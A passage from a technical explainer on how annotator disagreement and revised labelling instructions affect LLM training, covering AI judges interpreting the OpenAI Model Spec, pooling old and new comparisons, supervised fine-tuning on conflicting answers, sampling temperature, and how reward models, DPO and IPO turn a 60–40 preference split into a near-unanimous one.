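Revising and discussing instructions therefore seems to help, but agreement can drop again once the wording is settled. Neither project had the same people label the same items under the old and new wording, so the figures mix the effect of the revision with the effects of practice and of differences between the texts. They also don't show how many annotators keep using an old rule.

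When annotators join midway, the project usually has them label a few documents that already have approved labels, according to *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (Kim, Kim and Aizawa, 2026). If their agreement with those labels is too low, the project retrains them or, preferably, clarifies the instructions. When the instructions change, the project also has to update the approved labels, or newcomers will learn the old rule.

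### How consistently AI judges apply written rules

An AI judge can read the current instructions for every case, so earlier versions don't influence its labels. It can still interpret the wording differently from another judge. Researchers now often test for such differences using OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave the full document to three AI judges, Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges assessed 5,000 answers from OpenAI models to requests that set one value against another. Pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of the answers. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two judges, was 0.42. Claude flagged 48% of the answers as problematic, while the other two each flagged about 36%.

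Most disagreements came from different interpretations rather than oversights. One user wanted a home science curriculum without evolution or climate change. o3 accepted the answer because it contained no false statements, while Claude rejected it because leaving out established science made the curriculum inaccurate. The requests were designed to be difficult, so agreement on everyday questions is probably higher.

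Judges can also agree on a reading that defeats a rule's purpose. Under the Model Spec's rule on preventing imminent harm, the model should offer a disclaimer and generic advice in a dangerous situation. Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found in *SpecEval* that AI judges marked answers as violations for explaining how to perform CPR. The judges had followed the rule's wording, but CPR instructions might prevent the harm.

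Adding a rule may change how a judge applies the existing ones. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, simplified the Model Spec to 57 rules and tested six AI judges on 500 conversations. Depending on the judge, verdicts on 65% to 79% of the rules differed significantly when the judge was given the whole set rather than each rule alone. Almost all the shifts were towards leniency.

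In one conversation, a parent asked whether melatonin was safe to help a 10-year-old sleep. The answer called it generally safe and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when given only the rule against giving regulated advice, but none when given all 57 rules. "Be concise and conversational" was among the rules whose labels shifted most. A company that added a dozen rules on other subjects might therefore get different labels on pairs like A and B without changing its rule on length.

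Liao and colleagues also compared each judge's overall verdict with its separate verdicts on the individual rules. The two contradicted each other in roughly 10–30% of conversations with two rules and 40–80% with all 57. Some of this increase is expected, because 57 separate judgements provide more chances for at least one stray violation. The shifts on individual rules are better evidence because they don't have this problem. These shifts are not necessarily mistakes, since lawyers also read a clause in light of the rest of the document. Requiring judges to go through the rules one by one reduced the contradictions for three of the six judges and increased them for two.

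People find long instructions hard as well. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) wrote detailed definitions of harmful content, one more than 300 lines long, and gave them to both annotators and AI judges. For non-violent crime, three annotators were not unanimous on 301 of every 1,000 conversations, compared with 84 for three AI judges. For harassment the gap was small, at 43 compared with 38. Annotators often fell back on intuition. For example, some flagged death threats with no identifiable target, which the definition did not cover. Berlin and Swanda, who work for Cisco's AI security business, add that retraining every annotator after each revision would cost too much.

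But AI judges can agree with one another and still miss another reasonable reading of the instructions. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, had three trained examiners and 26 AI judges grade the same 15 answers to Thai bar exam questions. Three of the answers reached the right conclusion without citing the section of law that decided the case, an omission the official grading rules did not cover. Two examiners gave these answers between 6 and 8 points out of 10, and the third gave them 1 or 2. Of the AI judges, 22 scored close to the two more generous examiners, and none consistently matched the strict one. Three answers and one strict examiner are a small sample, but the result suggests that when a company replaces annotators with AI judges after revising its instructions, the labels may become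 more uniform partly because a reasonable minority reading has been lost.

Disagreement between judges can also be useful, since it shows which rules need work. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) made judgements on 5,000 real conversations more consistent both by rewriting ambiguous rules and by telling the judges how to interpret them.

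### Combining old and new comparisons

Once new labels arrive, the simplest thing the company can do with the old ones is combine them with the new ones. OpenAI did this in its summarisation project, training each reward model on all the labels collected so far.

Suppose the company with the health questions has 10,000 old comparisons, of which 70% favour the brief answer A, and 5,000 new ones, of which 20% do. The share of the pool that favours A is

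$$\frac{0.7\times 10{,}000 + 0.2\times 5{,}000}{15{,}000} = \frac{8{,}000}{15{,}000}\approx 0.533$$

Rearranging the Bradley-Terry formula, with $p$ as the share that favours A, gives the difference between the two scores:

$$r(A) - r(B) = \log\frac{p}{1-p} = \log\frac{8{,}000}{7{,}000}\approx 0.13$$

The reward model still scores A 0.13 points above B, although 80% of the comparisons made under the current instructions favour B. If it were trained on the new comparisons alone, it would score A 1.39 points below B. The company would need more than 6,667 new comparisons for the pooled data to favour B. This calculation assumes that the reward model cannot distinguish old comparisons from new ones. If the new ones have different prompts or better-written answers, it may partly separate them.

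The company has four alternatives to pooling:

| Treatment of the 10,000 old comparisons | Share favouring A | A's score minus B's |
|---|---|---|
| Pool them with the new ones | 53% | +0.13 |
| Count each as half a comparison | 45% | −0.20 |
| Count each as a tenth of a comparison | 28% | −0.93 |
| Discard them | 20% | −1.39 |
| Relabel them under the new instructions | about 20% | about −1.39 |
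| Keep them, with the instruction version as an input | 70% under the old version, 20% under the new | +0.85 under the old version, −1.39 under the new |

Down-weighting the old labels is easy, and any weight below 0.75 makes the reward model favour B. But the reward model still partly reflects a policy that the company has abandoned, and nothing in the data indicates the right weight.

Discarding the old labels removes the conflict, but it also removes two-thirds of the data, including comparisons that the revision doesn't affect, such as those where one answer was plainly false. OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) mentions that changing the instructions for human annotators may mean discarding data and going through a lengthy process of collecting it again. By contrast, when OpenAI improved its AI grader's prompts, the change applied to all the data at once.

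Relabelling keeps the prompts and answers but costs the most. For A's share to fall from 70% to 20%, at least 5,000 of the 10,000 labels must change, and someone has to identify which ones. At a dollar or more per label, relabelling the whole set would cost at least $10,000.

A company can save money by working out which cases the revision affects. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) includes a prompt for a language model to write short scenarios that comply with one version of a policy but violate another. Old comparisons that resemble those scenarios should go back to annotators first. An AI judge can also do the relabelling. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) describes relabelling Anthropic's published comparisons using the five most important rules for each pair, then training a new reward model on the results. Labels produced this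 way will reflect the AI judge's interpretation of the rules.

The last option is to include the instructions in the reward model's input, so that it learns to score an answer under a particular version. The company can then keep all its data and score new answers under the current version. Some evidence suggests that models can use instructions this way. In Berlin and Swanda's tests, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, a fairly small model designed to read whatever policy the user supplies, performed about as well as much larger models on most categories. However, a reward model that has seen only two versions might learn just to tell them apart, and fail to respond to the wording of a third.

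All of these options except pooling require the company to know which instructions each annotator was following. *Guidelines for the Annotation and Visualization of Legal Argumentation Structures* (2026) describes a project on court rulings that keeps versions of its instructions, its labels and its decisions on disputes, so that it can trace every label to the rules behind it. Without such records, the company can only guess from the date of each label, and it will guess wrong when an annotator missed the update and kept following the old instructions.

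For a narrow revision, relabelling the affected pairs and keeping the rest seems best. When a revision changes what the company means by a good answer, few old preferences can be trusted, and starting again may be cheaper than sorting them. These recommendations are based on arithmetic and scattered experience, not on an experiment comparing the options on the same data.

### When a dissenting label is an error

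Relabelling also assumes that the company is entitled to replace an annotator's judgement with another. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that this entitlement depends on which of three roles the annotators have.

**Extension.** Annotators apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. A label is wrong if the designers would have chosen differently, and they are free to overrule it. Coyne puts InstructGPT in this category, since its researchers wrote the instructions and answered annotators' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. On this view, a label becomes outdated as soon as the designers change their minds.

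Labels can serve as evidence because annotators provide information that the designers lack. On a factual question, such as whether a dose of medicine is correct, a label is an error when it is false. The designers' disagreement doesn't prove it false, so they have to take the dissent into account. Rewriting the instructions doesn't change the facts, so old labels about accuracy remain useful. If the question is what a community finds offensive, a sincere minority vote is part of the answer, and removing it makes the estimate of the community's views less accurate.

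One view is that annotators' decisions have authority because they represent the public, like members of a small legislature. On this view, a dissenter has been outvoted but hasn't made a mistake. The company might still correct a slip or reject an answer that no reasonable reading of the question allows. If it rewrites the question, however, it would have to ask the panel again, because relabelling the old votes itself would take back the authority it had given the annotators.

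Whether the 40 annotators who preferred the detailed answer about sleep were wrong therefore depends on what the company wants their labels for. If it wants brief answers and hired annotators to apply that policy, their labels are errors, even if sincere. If it wants to know what users like, their votes are evidence that some users prefer the detailed answer. If it has promised to follow a representative panel, answer A may win, but the 40 votes are still legitimate.

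For questions of style, Coyne favours extension, sometimes combined with evidence about what customers like. No fact settles these questions, and a company has some right to decide how its own product talks. For politically controversial questions, Coyne favours authority. One role may not suit a whole comparison. In the sleep answers, for example, length is a matter of style, but the accuracy of the caffeine advice is a matter of fact. Coyne proposes having annotators judge such qualities separately, with a process suited to each. This adds cost, and somebody still has to decide how much each quality counts.

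Instructions often leave the annotator's role unclear. OpenAI told InstructGPT's annotators to make sure answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", without specifying whether to go by company policy, their own judgement or the views of the public. Coyne suggests that such gaps may partly explain why annotators so often disagree. A company could test this by giving two groups of annotators the same pairs of answers, telling one group to apply company policy and the other to report their own preferences, and comparing their choices.

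## What supervised fine-tuning learns from conflicting answers

Annotators can disagree when they write answers as well as when they judge them. Suppose the company asks the 100 annotators to answer the sleep question themselves. Sixty write brief answers like A, 40 write detailed ones like B, and the company adds all 100 to the training set under the same prompt. The cross-entropy loss determines what the model learns from these conflicting answers.

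### The lowest loss reproduces the split

Let $q$ be the probability that the model answers in the style of A. Apart from the wording within each style, the average loss per answer is

$$L(q) = -0.6\log q - 0.4\log(1-q)$$

The slope of this curve is $-0.6/q + 0.4/(1-q)$, which is zero only at $q = 0.6$. The model with the lowest loss therefore gives A 60% of the time.

| Probability of A | Average loss |
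|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 |
| 60% | 0.673 |
| 90% | 0.984 |
| 99% | 1.848 |

A model that gives the brief answer 99% of the time has almost no loss on the 60 brief examples, but each of the 40 detailed examples adds 4.6 to its total loss.

This also follows from the individual training steps. When the model gives A 60% of the time, each brief example pushes it towards A with a force of 0.4, and each detailed example pushes it towards B with a force of 0.6. The 60 pushes towards A and the 40 towards B each total 24, so they cancel.

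Even the best model has a loss of 0.673 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), which is the entropy of the annotators' split. Any mismatch between the model and the annotators adds a Kullback-Leibler divergence to this minimum. With identical prompts, the model cannot tell whose answer comes next, so further training cannot bring the loss below 0.673. If every prompt is different, the model can go lower by memorising which style went with which prompt. Training on judgements with soft labels, which record the share of annotators behind each option, also relies on the loss being lowest when the model matches the annotators' split.

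### How sampling hides the minority

Training sets the probabilities, but the company chooses how to draw answers from them. The usual control is the temperature $\tau$. If a single token decides the style, the chance of A becomes

$$P_\tau(A) = \frac{0.6^{1/\tau}}{0.6^{1/\tau} + 0.4^{1/\tau}}$$

| Setting | Share of users who get A |
|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 60% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 64% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 69% |
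| Temperature 0.2 | 88% |
| Greedy decoding (always the likeliest token) | 100% |

A model can thus learn the annotators' split perfectly and still never show a user the detailed answer.

Low temperatures favour the most common opening word, though, which may not belong to the most common style. Suppose 40% of answers are detailed and all open with "Here", while the other 60% are brief and open with three different words, equally often. "Here" then has a probability of 40% and each of the other words has 20%, so greedy decoding gives every user the detailed answer. At temperature 0.5, 57% of users get it.

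### When each prompt has only one answer

Fine-tuning datasets usually have one answer per prompt. *Escaping the Mode Lottery* (Amin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "mode lottery" because the model is trained on only one of several valid kinds of answer to each prompt. It has to infer how common each kind is from similar prompts. If a dataset has many questions about sleep and stress, and 60% of the answers are brief, the model can learn to answer such questions briefly 60% of the time. For an unusual prompt, the dataset has no similar prompts from which to infer this.

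To work out when extra answers are worth collecting, Amin and colleagues calculate how much the average loss on a training set varies by chance:

$$\text{Variance} = \frac{V_x}{N} + \frac{V_{y|x}}{NK}$$

$N$ is the number of prompts and $K$ the number of answers to each. $V_x$ measures how much the loss varies between prompts, and $V_{y|x}$ how much it varies between answers to the same prompt. With 1,000 prompts and both variances equal to 1, going from one answer per prompt to four reduces the total from 0.002 to 0.00125. More answers per prompt cannot bring it below 0.001, because only new prompts reduce the first term.

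For a fixed budget, the best number of answers per prompt is

$$K^* = \sqrt{\frac{V_{y|x}}{V_x}\cdot\frac{C_p}{C_r}}$$

where $C_p$ is the cost of a prompt and $C_r$ the cost of an answer. If the two variances are equal and a prompt costs nine times as much as an answer, the company should collect three answers per prompt. But when people write the answers, an answer usually costs more than a question, and the formula then favours one answer per prompt unless the answers vary a great deal. Extra answers are cheap when a model writes them, but their split is the model's and may differ from the annotators'.

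Selecting which answers to train on can change the split again. Amin and colleagues show that keeping a random subset of the candidates preserves their proportions on average, while keeping the highest-scoring ones generally doesn't. Suppose a model writes four answers to the sleep question, each brief with probability 0.6, and a reward model always scores brief answers slightly higher. The top answer is detailed only if all four are, so about 97% of the answers kept for training are brief.

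Because the model has to infer the split across prompts, it can also learn false patterns. If the annotators who like detail happened to answer most of the medical questions, the model may learn that medical questions call for detail, even though the whole group would split 60–40 on them. If annotators write both the prompts and the answers, the wording of a prompt could reveal its author's preferred style. Xu and Jurgens cite several studies in which individual annotators' stable biases entered the training data and affected the model's performance.

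The model might also blend the styles, for example by opening with A's short advice and then adding B's list of daily habits. A well-trained model should avoid this because it predicts each token from the ones before it, so a brief opening makes a brief continuation more likely. How often blending happens in practice is unclear.

Groot, Lacunes and Ilia (2025), in *Learning to vary*, tested the value of having several answers on a much simpler task, guessing the next word of a text. Their dataset has 2,687 text openings, with about 40 people's guesses for each. They measured the gap between people and models by total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for ones with no overlap. A model that always gave A would be 0.4 away from the 60–40 split.

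| Training data | GPT-2 | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.607 | 0.812 |
| The text's actual next word | 0.612 | 0.805 |
| The most popular guess | 0.556 | 0.563 |
| All the guesses | 0.550 | 0.499 |
| For comparison: two halves of the human group | 0.443 | 0.443 |

Training on all the guesses worked best, although training on only the most popular guess produced most of the improvement. Training on the actual next word barely helped, but the text's author chose that word, so it isn't a fair substitute for one annotator's answer. In a separate test on GPT-2, 16 randomly chosen guesses per opening were enough for a substantial improvement. After training, however, Mistral was less accurate on factual questions with one right answer.

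### Repeated passes over the same examples

Good example answers are scarce, so engineers often train on them more than once. Each full pass through the training set is an epoch. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT's SFT models for 16 epochs in 2022. The validation loss, measured on examples kept out of training, began to rise after the first epoch, but human ratings of the answers kept improving.

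Conflicting styles offer one possible explanation. Take 100 different health questions with one answer each, 60 brief and 40 detailed. After one pass, the model may have learned that such answers are brief 60% of the time. After many passes, it has memorised that the question about snoring had a brief answer and the one about jet lag a detailed one. Suppose it now treats each new question like the most similar memorised one and gives that style a probability of 95%. It favours the brief style on 60% of new questions and the detailed style on the rest, while annotators still split 60–40 on every question. The model's favoured style then matches a random annotator's with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and its average loss on the choice of style is

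$$-0.52\log 0.95 - 0.48\log 0.05 \approx 1.46$$

This is more than double the floor of 0.673, but a reader who is happy with either style would see no decline in quality. Memorisation has made the model overconfident where annotators disagree. It gives a 95% probability to a style that they choose only 52% of the time.

In recent experiments, loss has also risen while quality held steady or improved. In *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 10,000 general instructions and had GPT-4o judge its answers. They tracked perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token.

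| Epochs | Perplexity on test answers | Win rate, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.90 | 5.9% |
| 3 | 3.23 | 10.3% |
| 6 | 6.67 | 11.6% |
| 10 | 21.88 | 10.8% |

Stopping at the lowest perplexity among these would have meant stopping after one epoch, with about half the best win rate.

In Ruan and colleagues' main experiments, on mathematics, longer training had drawbacks that the benchmark score did not reflect. A model trained for three epochs solved 75.6% of the problems in a standard test, and one trained for ten solved 76.4%. The second model's answers were less varied, and most of its predictions had a confidence above 90%. The average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 0.145 to 0.204. The second model also scored about two points lower on problems from less familiar sources. Ruan and colleagues explain that each repetition raises the probability of the recorded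 token and lowers that of every alternative, including valid ones. They recommend one to four epochs. Averaging the parameter changes from epochs 3 and 10 produced a model that outscored both models on the standard test and on the less familiar problems.

Much heavier repetition can help when the examples are long chains of reasoning. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026) compared training runs with the same number of updates. Olmo3-7B scored 12 to 26 percentage points higher on mathematics and science tests after 128 epochs on 400 examples than after one epoch on 51,200. Validation loss rose with more epochs, and the model's predictions became more concentrated. Part of the gain came from models learning to finish their answers. They completed 24% of them after one epoch and 89% after 32. The smaller Qwen3-4B, however,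 did best at eight epochs and had lost more than half of that score by 128.

These results support the earlier InstructGPT finding that a rising validation loss need not mean worse answers. But neither project tested how well a model preserves disagreement between annotators. Losing all but one route to the right answer may be harmless for a mathematics problem, but for the sleep question, the rising loss may be the only sign that the model no longer reflects the 60–40 split.

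### Training on the distribution of answers

When engineers know what share of people gives each answer, they can train a model on those shares directly. This is one way to achieve distributional alignment, in which the model gives each answer about as often as a chosen group of people does. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, tested this on the small model Llama-3.2 1B Instruct.

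The first dataset, OpinionQA, has 1,506 multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys. On one question about education spending, 53.8% of respondents called it a top priority and 34.0% called it important but not a top priority. Jo trained the model on 70% of the questions, using the share of respondents who chose each option as the target instead of only the most popular option. The measure was Wasserstein distance, which depends on how much probability has to move along the scale of options, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other.

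| Method | Average distance from survey answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.22 |
| One temperature for all questions | 0.17 |
| The best temperature for each question | 0.11 |
| Fine-tuning, on questions used in training | 0.12 |
| Fine-tuning, on new questions | 0.13 |

Fine-tuning did almost as well as choosing the best temperature for each question, a method that is impossible in practice because it requires knowing the survey results in advance. Temperature also cannot change the order of the options, so if the model ranks the wrong answer first, raising the temperature only makes the error smaller.

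Open-ended answers were harder to learn. Jo's second dataset comes from the game show *Family Feud*, which asks 100 people questions such as what they read besides books. After training on a tenth of the questions, the total variation distance between the model's answers and people's answers to new questions fell only from about 0.74 to 0.67. On a fifth of the new questions, none of the model's answers matched anything people had said.

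Training also made the OpinionQA model less accurate on most subjects in a general knowledge test and the Family Feud model more accurate. But the Family Feud model cut off about a third of its short stories and often told jokes without a punchline, probably because it had learned from very short answers. A company using this method would need to mix in ordinary examples or check for such damage.

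In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) trained larger models on more than 40 data sources, including surveys and individual people's ratings. They trained for only one epoch because cross-entropy estimates a distribution well only until the model overfits its examples. They then tested three models on seven new datasets. The fine-tuned models' outputs were closer to the target distribution than the pretrained models' in 10 of the 21 comparisons, equally close in 10 and further away in one.

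The companies' post-trained versions were further from the target than the pretrained ones in 20 of the 21 comparisons. On questions from an international opinion survey, the divergence for Google's Gemma 3 12B was 0.094 before post-training and 0.270 after it, compared with 0.077 for Sorensen and colleagues' version. SFT may not be the main cause, since post-training usually also includes preference optimisation. Sorensen and colleagues' models generally did worse than the companies' versions on standard ability tests, so the method isn't yet a replacement for ordinary post-training.

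### Losses that keep answers varied

Most companies have no survey shares for their prompts. Another approach changes the loss so that a single example doesn't crowd out every alternative. To check how serious the problem is, Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, first fine-tuned six models with ordinary cross-entropy and measured how much several answers to the same prompt overlapped in wording. Overlap increased in 11 of 12 comparisons, and answer quality improved. The exception was Qwen-3-8B on short stories, where earlier post-training still influenced its behaviour.

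*Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces the best-known alternative to cross-entropy, game-theoretic entropy maximisation (GEM). Under cross-entropy, training on "I like coffee" lowers the probability of "tea" and every other continuation of "I like", and this stops only when "coffee" has all the probability. GEM mainly lowers the probability of the most likely alternatives, and makes smaller updates once the example's token is much more likely than they are.

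A setting $\beta$ between 0 and 1 controls the effect. If the data contain the full split, GEM's ideal solution gives each answer a probability proportional to its share raised to the power $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.7$, the 60–40 split becomes about 57–43, which slightly overstates the minority. Klypa and Cherednichenko proved that GEM is equivalent to applying cross-entropy to a sharpened copy of the model's probabilities. Sampling from the ideal GEM model at temperature 0.7 therefore restores the 60–40 split exactly, whereas an ordinary model at that temperature gives 64–36.

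In Li and colleagues' tests on Llama-3.1-8B, training with GEM instead of cross-entropy hardly changed the quality of single answers. But with 100 attempts per programming problem, the GEM-trained model solved 82.5% of the problems, compared with 75.5% for the model trained with cross-entropy.

Klypa and Cherednichenko's own loss, TOFU, combines GEM with focal loss, which gives less weight to tokens the model already predicts well. For Mistral-12B on short writing prompts, overlap on a scale from 0 to 100 was 12.7 before fine-tuning. It rose to 44.5 with cross-entropy, 27.7 with GEM and 21.2 with TOFU, while quality was 4.2, 4.1 and 4.0 out of 5, respectively. *SED-SFT* (Chen, Liu and Meng, 2026) uses a more selective method, which encourages variety only at tokens where the model has room to explore. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, models trained this way scored one to two points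 higher than models trained with ordinary SFT.

These losses make answers more varied, but none of the tests measured whether the variety matched what annotators would write. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, stress that producing varied answers and matching annotators are different goals. A model that gave A and B equally often would be more varied than one that followed the 60–40 split, but less faithful to the annotators. Even a perfect overall match can hide errors. If one group chooses A 80% of the time and an equally large group chooses it 20% of the time, a model that swaps the groups' preferences still matches the combined 50–50 split.

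### Whether a model should match the split

*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) argues that a model should produce good answers, and that matching the whole distribution of answers is harder and may be unnecessary or even impossible with limited data. Where the distribution matters, the model could state its uncertainty instead.

The sleep question partly supports this view. Suppose users have the same preferences as the annotators and the model knows nothing about the individual user. If it always gives A, 60% of users get the style they prefer. If it gives A 60% of the time at random, only 52% do. Reproducing the split is therefore a poor way to choose a single answer, although a researcher would want a model that simulates a survey to do it.

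The split matters more for the next stage of training, when annotators compare the model's own answers. If the model gives A 60% of the time, 48% of randomly drawn pairs contain one answer of each style. If memorisation has raised A to 95%, fewer than 10% of pairs contain both styles.

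## How reward models and preference optimisation turn a split vote into one answer

After supervised fine-tuning on the annotators' own answers, a model would ideally give answer A to 60% of users. The remaining steps of the round, which use the annotators' comparisons, can push that share close to 100%, even if the reward model learns the vote perfectly.

Suppose the company trains a reward model on all 100 votes as separate labels. The Bradley-Terry model then gives A a lead of

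$$r(A)-r(B)=\log\frac{0.6}{0.4}\approx 0.405$$

Converting this lead back into a probability gives exactly 60%, so the scores still preserve the 60–40 split. The split disappears when the company trains the policy to earn high scores.

### The best policy under the KL penalty

For a single prompt, the policy $\pi$ has to maximise its average reward minus the KL penalty:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

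The sums run over all possible answers $y$. To find the maximum, define a new distribution $\pi^*$, which multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the reward:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\,r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

Dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(y)=\beta\log\big(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)+\beta\log Z$. Substituting this for $r(y)$ in the objective cancels the reference model and leaves

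$$J(\pi)=-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)+\beta\log Z$$

The last term is the same for every policy. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) gives the full proof.

With only two answers, $Z$ cancels from the ratio:

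$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\times e^{\,0.405/\beta}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\times 1.5^{\,1/\beta}$$

If the reference model gives A and B equally often, the outcome depends only on β:

| β | Odds of A against B | Share of users who get A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 to 1 | 88% |
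| 0.1 | 58 to 1 | 98% |

At β = 0.1, the value Meta used for Llama 3, moving from an even split to 98% raises the average reward by about 0.20 and adds a penalty of only 0.06. Stopping at 60% would add almost no penalty, but would raise the reward by only 0.04.

Sampling from the fine-tuned model at low temperatures produced the same shares, because β has the same mathematical effect as a temperature here. But a company can raise the sampling temperature, whereas the effect of β is built into the trained model. Bringing the 98% share back down to 60% would take a temperature of 10, which would make the rest of the text incoherent.

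The reference model rarely starts from an even split:

| Reference model's share of A | Policy's share at β = 1 | At β = 0.5 | At β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 2% | 37% |
| 10% | 14% | 20% | 87% |
| 50% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 60% | 69% | 77% | 99% |

In the bottom row, SFT has already taught the model the annotators' split, so their preference counts twice, once through the reference model and once through the reward. Even with β at 1, the policy gives A 69% of the time.

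The top row shows the opposite problem. If the reference model almost never gives A, training at β = 1 barely changes that when only a small majority of annotators prefer A. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) say this influence of the reference model causes what they call preference collapse, in which a policy gives almost no weight to a minority preference. They show that replacing the KL divergence with others from the same family does not remove the influence. Apart from coincidences, the policy matches the reward model's split only when β is 1 and the reference model gives the answers equal probability.

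These figures describe the end point of ideal training, in which the policy can take any form and the algorithm finds the best one. Real training stops earlier, which leaves more of the split intact. But Xiao and colleagues point out that the target itself is skewed, and stopping early does not correct it.

DPO leads to the same result. Rafailov and colleagues derived its loss from the rearranged formula for $r(y)$ above. The term $\beta\log Z$ is the same for both answers, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. With 60 labels for A and 40 for B, the DPO loss is lowest when A's implied score is 0.405 higher than B's. If the two answers start out equally likely, A's share at β = 0.1 is again 98%.

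### When the labels look unanimous

So far, the company has trained on every vote, but according to Zhang and colleagues, the standard practice is to combine several annotators' labels by majority vote. The 100 votes on sleep then become a single label that prefers A, the same label they would produce if all 100 annotators had chosen A.

The loss on this pair is $-\log\sigma(d)$, where $d$ is A's lead. The loss is 0.51 at a lead of 0.405, 0.13 at a lead of 2 and 0.007 at a lead of 5. It keeps falling as the lead grows, so no finite lead minimises it. An infinite lead outweighs the KL penalty at any β, so the optimal policy gives A every time.

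Using few annotators can also hide disagreement. If 80% of people prefer one answer in a pair, three annotators chosen at random will all pick it about half the time. With only one annotator per pair, the data can't show any disagreement about that pair.

However, single labels can distort a split less than majority votes do. Suppose many questions like the one about sleep each divide people 60–40 in favour of the brief answer. With one annotator per question, about 60% of the labels favour the brief answer, and a reward model that treats the questions alike can still learn a lead of about 0.405. If the company instead uses the majority vote of three annotators, the share rises to 65%. It reaches 73% with nine annotators and about 97% with a hundred. Adding annotators therefore makes the labels less representative of how people vote if the company keeps only the majority verdict.

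A separate reward model gives some protection against infinite leads because its training is limited in practice. The lead stays finite, so the KL penalty still has some effect. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues consider this underfitting crucial to the success of RLHF. DPO has no such protection because its loss sets no limit on the lead. With β = 0.1, bringing the loss on one pair down to 0.01 would require the policy's odds of A against B to grow by a factor of about $10^{20}$, though engineers stop training long before that.

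Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues demonstrated the problem using three possible answers and one recorded comparison for each pair, in which *a* beat both *b* and *c*, and *b* beat *c*. Over 18,000 training steps, DPO converged on always giving *a*, at every penalty strength they tried. They also warn that DPO can drive an answer's probability to zero if the answer has never won a comparison. This is common in real datasets, where many answers appear only once.

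### Limiting the gap with IPO

DPO has this problem because it works with log-odds, which have no upper limit. On that scale, raising a preference from 99% to 99.9% counts as much as raising it from 50% to 91%. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed an alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), which uses the preference probability itself, and this cannot exceed 1. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains that IPO aims to maximise the chance that people prefer the policy's answer to one from a fixed comparison policy, while staying close to the reference model.

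In practice, IPO trains on preference pairs with a squared loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\left[\Big(\log\rho_\theta(y_w)-\log\rho_\theta(y_l)-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2\right]$$

The ratio $\rho_\theta$ is the same as in the DPO loss. The difference between the two logarithms is the gap that training opens between the preferred answer and the other one. Under DPO, a wider gap always lowers the loss on a pair. IPO sets a target for the gap of $1/(2\beta)$, which is 5 when β = 0.1, and penalises a gap above the target as much as one the same distance below it.

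If the company keeps all 100 votes, 60 labels pull the gap towards $+1/(2\beta)$ and 40 pull it towards $-1/(2\beta)$. The best compromise is a fifth of the target, or $0.1/\beta$. From an even start, A's share is then:

| β | DPO, separate votes | DPO, one majority label | IPO, separate votes | IPO, one majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 100% | 52% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 100% | 55% | 73% |
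| 0.1 | 98% | 100% | 73% | 99% |

IPO restores the effect of β on unanimous labels, but it cannot recover a vote the company has already discarded. With one majority label and β = 0.1, a model trained with IPO still gives A 99% of the time. The target is the same whether the vote was 51–49 or 99–1. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) criticises IPO for this uniform target, which strengthens the training signal on close pairs and weakens it on clear ones.

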